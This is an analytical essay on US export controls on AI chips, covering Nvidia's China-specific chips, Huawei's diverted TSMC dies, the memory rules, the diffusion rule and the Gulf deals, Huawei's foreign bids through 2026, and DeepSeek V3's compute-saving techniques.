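Within weeks of the 2022 controls, Nvidia was selling a replacement for the A100 in China. The controls restricted a chip only if both its processing speed and its interconnect speed reached set thresholds, so Nvidia left the processing speed alone and cut the interconnect from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second to make the A800. In 2023 it also cut the interconnect speed of the much faster H100 to make the H800. DeepSeek later trained its best-known models on H800s.

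A slower interconnect makes training less efficient, but engineers can hide much of the delay by having chips calculate while they wait for data. BIS concluded that chips its limits didn't cover could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". For about a year, the most prominent part of the new policy made AI training in China only modestly less efficient.

BIS closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the interconnect condition. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slowly it exchanged data with other chips. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, officials said the new limits would cover the A800 and H800.

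At the same time, BIS added a lower threshold, a TPP of 1,600, for chips with a performance density of 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The lower threshold was meant to "preempt future workarounds", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

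If Nvidia had cut an H800 into four small chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, and a buyer could put the four back together. But each would still have a density of 19.4, so all four would be restricted under the new test. To keep its density under 5.92, a chip with a TPP of almost 4,800 would need an area of more than 811 square millimetres, close to the largest that a standard machine can print in one piece.

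BIS created a second tier below these limits for chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. An exporter had to notify BIS before shipping these chips to China and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it needed a licence. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside both parts of this tier.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
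|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 has a faster interconnect than the A100. BIS had stopped measuring that, so Nvidia put it back.

The 2023 revision did make a large difference to training. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H800's TPP, so Chinese companies could no longer buy most of the processing power per chip that they could before. BIS also began requiring licences for controlled chips going to the foreign branches of Chinese companies and to more countries through which chips might reach China.

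### Huawei's Mate 60 Pro

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. The research firm TechInsights took one apart and found a Huawei-designed processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. Huawei had lost access to TSMC in 2020, and many people had doubted that it could return to high-end phones.

People who expected substitution took the phone as proof that it was happening. Less than a year after the October rules, a sanctioned company and a sanctioned factory had made its chip without EUV machines. The phone sold well to ordinary customers, so SMIC had a paying customer while it practised making the chips.

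Supporters of the controls noted how far behind the chip was. TSMC had been making 7-nanometre chips in volume since 2018, and Huawei's 2020 flagship phone had used a 5-nanometre processor from TSMC, a generation ahead of the new chip. SMIC had made the new chip with foreign DUV machines, most of which it had presumably bought before the restrictions. Raimondo told Congress that she had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale.

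TechInsights had already reported in July 2022 that SMIC was making a simple 7-nanometre chip for bitcoin mining. SMIC had therefore reached that generation before the October rules, so the Mate 60 Pro is not evidence that it did so in spite of them. SMIC did show with the phone that it could go on to make a complicated chip in commercial quantities after the rules came in, which was more than many supporters of the controls had expected.

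Phone processors are also a poor guide to AI chips, which are several times larger. If flaws fall at random on a silicon wafer, the share of chips with no flaw is roughly *e* to the power of minus (flaws per square centimetre × chip area). At 0.5 flaws per square centimetre, 61 percent of one-square-centimetre chips have no flaw, but only 5 percent of six-square-centimetre chips do. The real difference is smaller, because a maker can switch off the faulty parts of a big AI chip and sell the rest. But a factory that can supply millions of phones may still struggle to supply AI data centres. SMIC did not publish its yields, so both sides relied on outside estimates.

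### Three million dies from TSMC

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips and found that the main die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, came from TSMC. Huawei could not legally order from TSMC. TSMC found that the die matched one it had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying that company. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

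McGuire says TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's later chip, the 910C, uses two dies, so these were enough for up to 1.5 million chips. At 60 percent of an H100's compute each, those chips would match about 900,000 H100s. That is an upper limit, because Huawei would lose some dies in assembly and needed memory for all the chips. It is still several times the 200,000 AI chips that the Commerce Department expected China to make in all of 2025.

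The discovery cast doubt on observers' view that earlier Ascend sales showed SMIC making up for the lost supply of Nvidia chips. McGuire thinks most or even all of the 910Bs and 910Cs may have contained Taiwanese dies. On this reading, Huawei deceived TSMC because SMIC couldn't make enough dies, which suggests that the equipment controls were working but the chip controls were poorly enforced.

A skeptic of the controls can answer that the buyer got the hardware either way. TSMC is about the easiest manufacturer in the world for Washington to watch, and Huawei still obtained millions of dies from it. Diversion can also help substitution. Besides adding compute, the dies let Chinese companies start moving their software to Ascend chips and finding the chips' faults while SMIC was still learning to make the dies itself.

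BIS's October 2023 rules gave chip factories a list of warning signs to help them spot restricted designs from Chinese customers, but according to McGuire, production of such chips continued into 2024. In January 2025, BIS told factories to presume that a chip made at 16 nanometres or below was a restricted AI chip unless a trusted designer or packaging company showed otherwise.

### High-bandwidth memory and the rules of December 2024

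Huawei still needed high-bandwidth memory to turn its dies into working AI chips, and it could buy that memory abroad until the end of 2024. BIS added the memory to the controls on 2 December 2024, almost 26 months after the first rules, and gave exporters until 31 December to comply. Chinese firms therefore had more than two years to stockpile memory, although BIS had refused to delay the 2022 rules because it feared stockpiling.

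The test for memory resembles the density test for processors. It divides the speed of a memory stack, in gigabytes a second, by its area in square millimetres. If the result is above 2, the seller needs a licence to sell the stack to China. All the HBM in production at the time exceeded that threshold. Memory already mounted beside a permitted processor was exempt, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

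BIS also allowed some older stacks, with a result below 3.3, to go to a packaging plant without a licence. The conditions reflect its worry about memory not yet packaged with a chip. The chip's designer must buy the stacks directly, and the seller must ship them straight to the plant. Someone must then check that the number of stacks in the finished chips matches the number shipped. If more than 1 percent are missing without explanation, the seller must report it to BIS within 60 days.

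This control has probably constrained Huawei more than any other rule aimed at finished components. McGuire cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would have enough memory to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

The same package tightened the equipment controls, adding 24 types of machine and three types of software tool, and made 140 additions to the Entity List, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that it acted because Chinese factories had kept buying machines made outside the United States, many of which contained American technology or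 chips made with American tools. BIS now claimed authority over such machines when they were bound for certain Chinese companies. It told sellers to assume that any machine with a chip in it was covered.

This resembles the foreign availability problem of 1979, but this time the United States responded by extending its law to the other suppliers' goods. BIS exempted countries it trusted to run their own controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands. It also kept a small part of the old test by promising case-by-case review where an uncontrolled foreign machine could do the same job.

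### Early objections and the replies

BIS received 43 public comments on the October 2022 rules. The commenters anticipated most of what critics still say.

One commenter objected that American companies often reinvest their Chinese revenue in research and development, which keeps them ahead of Chinese and other foreign rivals. BIS agreed that trade with China was important and said it had kept the controls narrow, but added that such concerns "cannot deter BIS" from protecting national security.

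BIS was lucky with AI chips. Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion to $61 billion in the year to January 2024 because customers outside China wanted more chips than it could make. The objection is stronger for equipment makers, which had no comparable boom to permanently replace their Chinese customers. Triolo cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that found "significant costs on domestic firms" producing the controlled technologies. He also complains that the government did no cost-benefit analysis before the October rules.

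Other commenters warned that American controls would not hold if other countries kept selling. One thought the United States would struggle to keep its lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies. Another expected foreign manufacturers to design American parts out of their products. A third proposed that if allies would not adopt similar rules, BIS should license civilian sales of anything that buyers could readily get from other countries "in both quantity and quality". BIS said that it was reviewing the matter continuously and talking to allies, and that it would submit the controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that succeeded CoCom. Wassenaar works by consensus, however, so Russia, as a member, could block them.

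The United States instead persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to adopt their own equipment controls, which took effect during 2023. Chinese chipmakers bought machines before then, and China's share of ASML's machine sales about doubled between 2022 and 2023, though many of those machines were for making older kinds of chips. The commenters were right about the leak, as BIS acknowledged when it explained the December 2024 rules. The chokepoints still gave the United States leverage in negotiations, because it needed only a few governments to agree.

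Commenters also predicted retaliation. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements and magnets made from them, which are needed for American missiles and many other products. China acted two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so the chip rules were at most one cause among several, though Triolo blames the technology controls.

### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-reliance?

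The remaining objection was that the controls would push China to build its own chip industry. One commenter said the controls had already given "a significant boost" to Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials. Triolo claims more broadly that they have "demonstrably accelerated" Chinese alternatives, and that Chinese toolmakers now compete with American ones outside China.

China's policy of self-reliance is much older than the October 2022 rules. BIS notes that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. In 2014 the government set up a national chip investment fund with about 139 billion yuan. Its 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, set targets for China to make 40 percent of its core components and materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, before the United States restricted the company.

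But the Chinese government was still far from the self-reliance it wanted. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made only about 16 percent of the chips the country used in 2020. Chinese companies had little reason to buy domestic chips and machines when they could freely buy better foreign ones, and a phone maker that chose worse chips would have lost customers.

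American restrictions began to change that calculation before 2022. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and in 2020 it stopped TSMC and other foreign factories from making Huawei's chips. It added SMIC to the list that December. Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers and now had to find a manufacturer at home. The Mate 60 Pro is therefore better evidence of the effects of the 2020 restrictions than of the October 2022 rules, which had been in force for less than eleven months when the phone was released.

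The 2022 rules extended the same pressure to companies that had not been targets, such as cloud firms that bought Nvidia chips and factories that bought American tools. By December 2024, BIS itself said that China had responded to the equipment controls by building more factories and funding its own toolmakers.

It is hard to tell from government spending how much the 2022 rules added to China's push to build its own chip industry. The second round of the national chip fund, in 2019, was about 204 billion yuan, roughly 50% larger than the first, and the third, in May 2024, was 344 billion. Since the fund was already growing before the rules, some of the later increase would have come anyway. The change in what private companies bought is harder to explain without the controls, because a Chinese factory that could still order any American machine would have had little reason to try an unproven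 Chinese one.

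## Chips for the Gulf and Southeast Asia, 2023 to 2025

American officials also had to decide how many chips companies could sell to countries that were neither close allies nor rivals. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had money, electricity and large ambitions in AI, but no chip industry, so they could not make their own chips as China did if Washington refused them. In their case, the substitution view therefore depends on backfill, meaning that Huawei would take the orders Nvidia lost. That would require buyers to accept a weaker chip and Huawei to have chips to spare.

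### Licences for the Middle East and the G42 deal

In 2023 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to the Gulf states and several other countries in the Middle East and Central Asia. Officials worried that Chinese institutions would rent chips in data centres there or buy them through shell companies.

The best-known applicant was G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with government backing, Chinese investments and Huawei equipment. After months of negotiation, it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed the Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In exchange, G42 got access to Nvidia chips.

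When G42, a rich buyer, could not freely get American chips, it gave up Huawei to get them. But Washington had offered it a way to qualify, and a company facing a flat refusal might have behaved differently. The delays also did some damage. Emirati sources told Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment that the Chinese government cited them as evidence of American arrogance and unreliability. Saudi Arabia, which faced the same restrictions, formed more joint ventures with Chinese companies such as Alibaba and invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of AI models, but neither move gave it a supply of Chinese AI chips.

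### Control, diffusion and leverage

Winter-Levy interviewed dozens of officials, executives and researchers about such cases for *The AI Export Dilemma* (December 2024) and sorted their opinions into three strategies.

Supporters of *control* want to limit the most advanced AI hardware to a small group of American allies. Winter-Levy associates this strategy with national security officials and with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to transform the balance of power within a few years. They worry that chips will leak to China, but also that a Gulf government could steal a model from a data centre on its own soil or seize the whole building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Some people who work on AI safety add that a race among four or five countries would be harder to slow down than a race between two.

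Supporters of *diffusion* want American companies to supply AI technology to as many countries as possible before Chinese companies do. They include chipmakers, Meta, the investor Marc Andreessen and researchers such as Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center. They argue that customers rarely switch once they have built on one company's cloud, and that controls on American satellites may have helped foreign rivals grow. Many also expect AI to spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, so they see little value in a short head start.

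*Leverage* means selling the chips with conditions attached. Heim and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would ask for security and safety measures, such as protection against the theft of models and checks on who uses a data centre. Others would ask for almost anything Washington wants, including distance from Huawei and votes at the United Nations.

The control strategy matches the restriction view, and diffusion matches the policy that people usually attach to the substitution view. The leverage strategy relies on both views. A buyer will make concessions for Nvidia chips only if Huawei cannot supply it, so the restriction view has to be right today. Supporters of leverage want to act quickly because they expect the substitution view to become right once Chinese factories produce enough chips to export. All three strategies therefore depend on how many chips Huawei can spare.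 In late 2024, Winter-Levy thought it could spare hardly any, because China could not meet its own demand and was unlikely to give up scarce chips to foreigners, but warned that this might not last.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It was an attempt to replace negotiations like the one over G42 with standard terms. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, described how it divided the world into three groups:

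- Eighteen close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost without restriction.
- China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes stayed cut off.
- Everyone else, from India and Israel to Poland and the Gulf states, fell into a middle group with limits on total computing power.

The rule set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), so the faster the chips, the fewer a buyer could import. A middle-group country could import about 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, which analysts usually convert to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, but there were several ways to get more.

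| Route into a middle-group country | Limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 H100-equivalents per company per year | None; no licence needed |
| Ordinary licensed sales | About 50,000 per country through 2027 | A licence |
| Country with an agreement with Washington | About 100,000 through 2027 | Whatever the two governments agree |
| Local company with "national validated end user" status | About 320,000 over two years | Physical and cyber security, and human rights assurances |
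| American cloud company with "universal" status | 7 percent of its total compute in any one middle-group country | At least half its compute in the United States |

Purchases by a company with national validated status did not count towards its country's cap. American cloud companies could also place no more than 25 percent of their chips in total outside the United States and its closest allies. A company with a million chips could put up to 70,000 in the UAE and up to 250,000 across the middle group, and had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

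The rule also restricted the export of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, if the developer kept them private and had trained the model with more computing power than anyone had used up to then.

Few countries would have reached these limits soon. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, pointed out that most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 such chips. They thought India would probably hit its cap quickly and should get a higher one, and that the 7 percent limit did little for security. But they wanted to cut the allowance for small orders from 1,700 chips to about 300, because a smuggler could set up several shell companies and claim the full allowance for each.

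### The backfill prediction and the reply

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. The industry's main strategic argument was that countries in the middle group would resent the caps and paperwork and buy from China instead, giving companies such as Huawei and Alibaba most of the world market.

This argument is more plausible for inference than for training. A government that wants a chatbot for its civil servants doesn't need a hundred thousand of the best chips. If Washington will not allow a large American data centre in the country, that government may prefer a local one with Chinese chips to renting capacity in Virginia, because it would keep control of its data.

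Biden's officials had spent much of the previous year on this possibility. According to Winter-Levy, they replied that they had no evidence that China could export many AI chips. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced chips, and China was still importing and smuggling weaker Western ones.

The production figures supported the officials' position. The Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. If Huawei had exported 20,000 of its 910Cs, each with 60 percent of an H100's performance, they would have replaced 12,000 H100s, about a quarter of the cap for one middle-group country. Any such exports would also have left fewer chips for Chinese AI developers, worsening China's own shortage.

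### Repeal and the Gulf agreements

The caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, although formally repealing it took much longer.

That day the department also warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips. It reasoned that Huawei needed an American licence under the foreign direct product rules to have the chips made, and did not have one. Anyone who knowingly uses a product made in breach of the rules may also be breaking them, even in a third country. Washington had dropped its caps on American chips for the middle group and was now trying to deter those countries from buying Chinese ones.

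President Trump visited the Gulf that week. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, with 18,000 GB300s, then its best chip, as the first of several hundred thousand over five years. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. Under a preliminary agreement, according to press reports, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. That yearly limit was ten times what the diffusion rule's basic cap had allowed over three years.

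In return, the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, prevent diversion, and pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. This was leverage in Winter-Levy's sense, but the terms were much more generous than Biden's.

The Commerce Department did not authorise sales to G42 and Humain until November 2025, six months after the visit. Each company could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements. That is between 90,000 and 130,000 H100-equivalents per company, depending on the type of calculation. It is more than the basic cap for a whole country, but far less than the 320,000 that G42 could have sought under the Biden rule if it had qualified for validated status. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned just before the repeal that country-by-country deals would bog officials down, and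 the six-month wait for the first large approvals fits that warning.

An authorisation is also only permission to import. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in place in the UAE, or about 6,800 H100s measured by TPP, all under licences granted during the Biden administration. It had received licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s that September. The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus were due in 2026.

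### Malaysia's 3,000 Ascends

Six days after the Commerce Department announced the repeal of the diffusion rule, the prediction that buyers would turn to other suppliers seemed to come true. On 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said her country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale". Taipei Times (2025) reported that her prepared remarks included a promise of 3,000 units by 2026. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, shared reports of the speech to justify repealing the rule.

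Teo's office withdrew the remarks within a day. The project belonged to a company called Skyvast and its Chinese partner Leadyo, and the ministry said it was not a government project. Developing Telecoms reported that Teo had described the initial system as running on eight Ascend chips. Even those eight are in doubt, because a Huawei spokesman said no Ascends had been sold in Malaysia, according to Malay Mail (2025). Both statements could be true if Leadyo had brought the chips from China itself.

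The episode is poor evidence for Sacks's conclusion. If all 3,000 units had been 910Cs and had arrived, they would have matched the performance of about 1,800 H100s. The diffusion rule would have let a single Malaysian company buy nearly that many from Nvidia every year without a licence. The plan was far too small to reach the rule's caps, so the caps cannot have pushed Malaysia towards Huawei. Perhaps the rule had annoyed the Malaysians enough to make them look elsewhere, but a firm with a Chinese partner may simply have wanted Chinese chips.

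### Huawei's offers abroad in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Huawei offered a couple of thousand processors to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia but completed no sale, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. The company offered its second-best model because it was making too few 910Cs. In June 2026, the head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business said the company was considering Ascend chips for that region (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

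Huawei made the most detailed offer in Egypt in August 2026. It proposed to supply, within 12 months, 1,408 of its top Ascend 950 chips for training and 600 more chips, either 950s or old 910Bs, for inference. Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business newspaper, reported that the data centres were for military, surveillance and other government use. Stan estimated that the whole order would match the capability of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. The offer still prompted the State Department to start assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

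President Xi Jinping visited Cairo at the start of September. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that Egypt soon afterwards announced its first large AI data centre, a $1 billion, 200-megawatt project using Nvidia technology. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, 200 megawatts could run about 100,000 chips, though $1 billion would pay for far fewer. Egypt could still buy Huawei's much smaller system, since the two would serve different purposes.

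Malaysia has come closer to choosing Huawei. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, relayed a Bloomberg report in September that the government was leaning towards Huawei's 910C for a 2 billion ringgit project to keep control of national data. Malaysia's would have been the first foreign government known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones, and Washington had specifically warned buyers about the 910C. In late October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim to ask for a role for American companies. Malaysia is now preparing two systems, one American and one Chinese, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026).

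| Date | Place | Huawei chips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia (Skyvast and Leadyo) | 8 said to be running, 3,000 planned | Minister's remarks withdrawn; Huawei denied any sale |
| 2025 | Gulf and Southeast Asia | A couple of thousand offered | No completed sale |
| June 2026 | Latin America | No figure | Under consideration |
| August 2026 | Egypt | 2,008 offered | No sale reported; Egypt announced a large Nvidia-based centre |
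| September to December 2026 | Malaysia (national project) | No figure | One American and one Chinese system in preparation |

### Why the backfill stayed small

When Huawei bid in Egypt, nineteen months after the diffusion rule came out, nobody had confirmed a completed export of Ascend chips. Officials had said that Huawei had none to spare, and they were right for longer than they had reason to expect. In September 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had postponed its plans to sell abroad because it could not meet demand in China, the same reason Winter-Levy gave in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, identifies high-bandwidth memory as the immediate limit on Huawei's production, so the memory controls of December 2024 are probably helping to restrict the supply of Ascend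 chips to Egypt as well as within China.

It is harder to say how many countries wanted to switch. Because of the repeal, Washington never imposed the caps that were expected to drive buyers away, and the Gulf companies had permission to buy Nvidia chips within months. A supporter of diffusion can fairly say that the Gulf stayed with American suppliers because the United States sold to it. American pressure also makes the evidence harder to interpret, since a government that turns Huawei down may be worried about the legal warning or may have received a better offer from the State Department.

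Huawei could have replaced only a tiny share of the Gulf's US chips, even if buyers there had wanted to switch. The two authorisations of November 2025 covered up to 70,000 GB300s, which have at least as much computing power as 175,000 H100s. Huawei would have needed almost 300,000 910Cs to replace them, about 1.5 times as many as the Commerce Department expected China to make in all of 2025.

Huawei can still supply small projects if Beijing thinks the sale is worthwhile. A couple of thousand Ascend chips may be enough for a national data project or a surveillance system. Such orders hardly affect who has the most compute, but they give middle-sized countries a way to bargain with Washington. Egypt and Malaysia both got high-level American attention after they talked to Huawei. Winter-Levy had described leverage as something Washington would use on these countries.

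In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations found no known large AI cluster abroad that belonged to a Chinese company, and no offer since then has changed that. The closest to an exception is a Huawei Cloud service that rents out clusters of Ascend 950s, which opened to overseas customers on 30 November 2026. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) gives no location for the chips. If they are in China, Huawei can serve foreign customers without exporting any chips, but the service is of little use to a government that wants to keep its data at home. Chinese companies that need computing power in Southeast Asia mostly rent Nvidia chips there.

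## What DeepSeek's models showed about working with fewer chips, 2024 to 2025

Huawei had hardly any chips to spare for foreign buyers and too few for China's own developers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek raised another possibility, that a buyer short of chips might manage with fewer.

On 20 January 2025, a week after the Biden administration published the diffusion rule, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had unveiled four months earlier. DeepSeek charged roughly 4 percent of OpenAI's price, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, and let anyone download the model. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors worried that AI developers would need fewer of its chips.

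DeepSeek's low price compared with o1's is weak evidence that its models cost less to run, since OpenAI had little competition for o1 and could charge well above its running cost. DeepSeek's training cost of less than $6 million changed the debate more than any other figure.

### What the $5.6 million covered

That figure is for V3, the model that DeepSeek released in December 2024 and then turned into R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, the chips with slowed connections. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days with every chip running. Nearly all of that time went to the main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour, which put the total cost at $5.576 million.

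DeepSeek said this figure excluded its earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the further training that produced R1, and it prices the chips as if they were rented. At around $30,000 a chip, buying 2,048 H800s would have cost about $60 million before networking or buildings. DeepSeek owned more chips than that, although outside estimates of how many varied widely.

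Comparing one training run with another is fairer than comparing the $5.6 million with the whole budgets of American AI companies, as many people did. The figure excludes research, which may be the largest part of the cost, since OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, against 2.7 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released six months earlier and which DeepSeek considered comparable. By these estimates, V3 needed about an eighth of the computation. Epoch labels its figure for the Anthropic model speculative, but even a saving half as large would be impressive.

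### How DeepSeek saved computation

DeepSeek's largest saving probably came from using only a small part of the model at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and most of them are in small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router picks eight experts, so only 37 billion parameters, or 5.5 percent, are used. Using all of them would take about 18 times as much arithmetic, but the true saving is smaller because a conventional model of the same quality would need fewer than 671 billion parameters. Routers also tend to overuse a few experts and neglect others. DeepSeek dealt with this by slightly lowering an expert's score when it was overloaded and raising it when it was underused.

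A second technique saves memory when the model is answering. To write each new token, a model uses stored information about the earlier ones, normally two long lists of numbers per token, called the keys and values. DeepSeek trained V3 to store a short summary instead and rebuild what it needs from that. A standard design with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while V3 stores 576. Many rival models had already cut this memory in other ways, so V3's advantage over them was smaller than this 57-fold difference. The saving is still useful for a country short of high-bandwidth memory.

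DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. With 8-bit numbers, a few unusually large values can force the chip to round off all the small ones, so DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups. They also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits when adding, so they regularly moved running totals into a more precise format. In trials on two smaller models, the error differed from that of 16-bit training by less than 0.25 percent. The speedup does not raise a chip's TPP, because TPP adjusts for bit length.

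The last big saving came from working around the H800's slow connections. Experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them, and DeepSeek found that the chips would spend about as long communicating as calculating. It wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that pairs two batches of work so that the chips can process one while transferring data for the other. It also sent each token to no more than four servers, since the links between servers were about a third as fast as those inside them. With these changes, nearly all the communication took place during calculation. But DeepSeek had to set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 percent, to manage the traffic, which is a fair indication of the remaining loss of efficiency.

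Only this work on communication was clearly a response to the export controls. The other techniques help a developer with any number of chips, and DeepSeek had already used the experts and the compressed memory in its previous model. Not all the ideas were new, either. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google had used experts in a translation model in 2020, and that the French company Mistral's version came out in January 2024. DeepSeek's achievement was to make these techniques work together at a very large scale.

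### Scarcity as a teacher

People who expected substitution thought DeepSeek had shown that engineering can compensate for having fewer or weaker chips. The controls were based on the assumption that a developer needs huge numbers of the best chips to compete, but DeepSeek had come close to the leaders with 2,048 deliberately weakened ones. In their view, the efficiency penalty of weaker chips would matter less each year, and Huawei's chips might be good enough sooner than their specifications would indicate.

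Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, argues that Chinese developers became skilled at working with fewer chips because of the shortage. He told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that they made attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others, about ten times as efficient. American companies, he said, had at first simply used more compute. His argument is plausible, but the effect of the shortage is hard to separate from the ordinary wish to spend less, which American companies have too.

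Supporters of restriction replied that DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips that had been legal to sell to China because of a gap in the first rules. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counted 790,000 A800s and H800s sold to China before BIS closed that gap. V3's final training run used about a quarter of one percent of them. V3 is therefore little evidence of what China could do with its own chips, and it also shows that the controls could never have prevented a single training run of this size.

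They also argued that anyone can use an efficiency gain once it is public. DeepSeek had published its methods, and Rhodium Group expected developers elsewhere to adopt them and build bigger models with the compute they saved. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has a commercial interest in the matter, made a similar case that January in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. In a passage quoted by Willison, he wrote that developers are "constantly coming up with ideas" that save compute, and guessed that such gains came to about fourfold a year. Companies usually put the savings into better models.

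Supporters of restricting access most like to cite a remark by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. He told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The remark suggests that DeepSeek's engineers did not regard their own efficiency as a full replacement for hardware, but he made it six months before R1, so it doesn't prove that the ban was holding the company back much.

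In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of distillation, or training their models on the answers of American ones. The agencies said this had let DeepSeek understate its costs. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Distillation would not change the number of GPU-hours in V3's training run. But if the agencies are right, American companies had paid for some of what the model learned, and a developer without such models to learn from would have needed more compute.

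### What equal gains do to a lead

A simple calculation shows how far the two readings conflict. A developer's effective compute is its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose a large developer has 100 units of hardware and a small one has 10, neither buys more, and both adopt every new method as soon as it appears. Suppose also that a certain capability, such as finding serious software flaws without help, takes 1,600 units of hardware with today's methods. To reach it, the large developer needs methods 16 times as efficient as today's, and the small one needs a 160-fold improvement.

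| Shared efficiency gain per year | Ratio of effective compute | Large developer gets there after | Small developer gets there after | Delay between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 | Never | Never | – |
| 2 times | 10 to 1 | 4.0 years | 7.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 4 times | 10 to 1 | 2.0 years | 3.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 8 times | 10 to 1 | 1.3 years | 2.4 years | 1.1 years |

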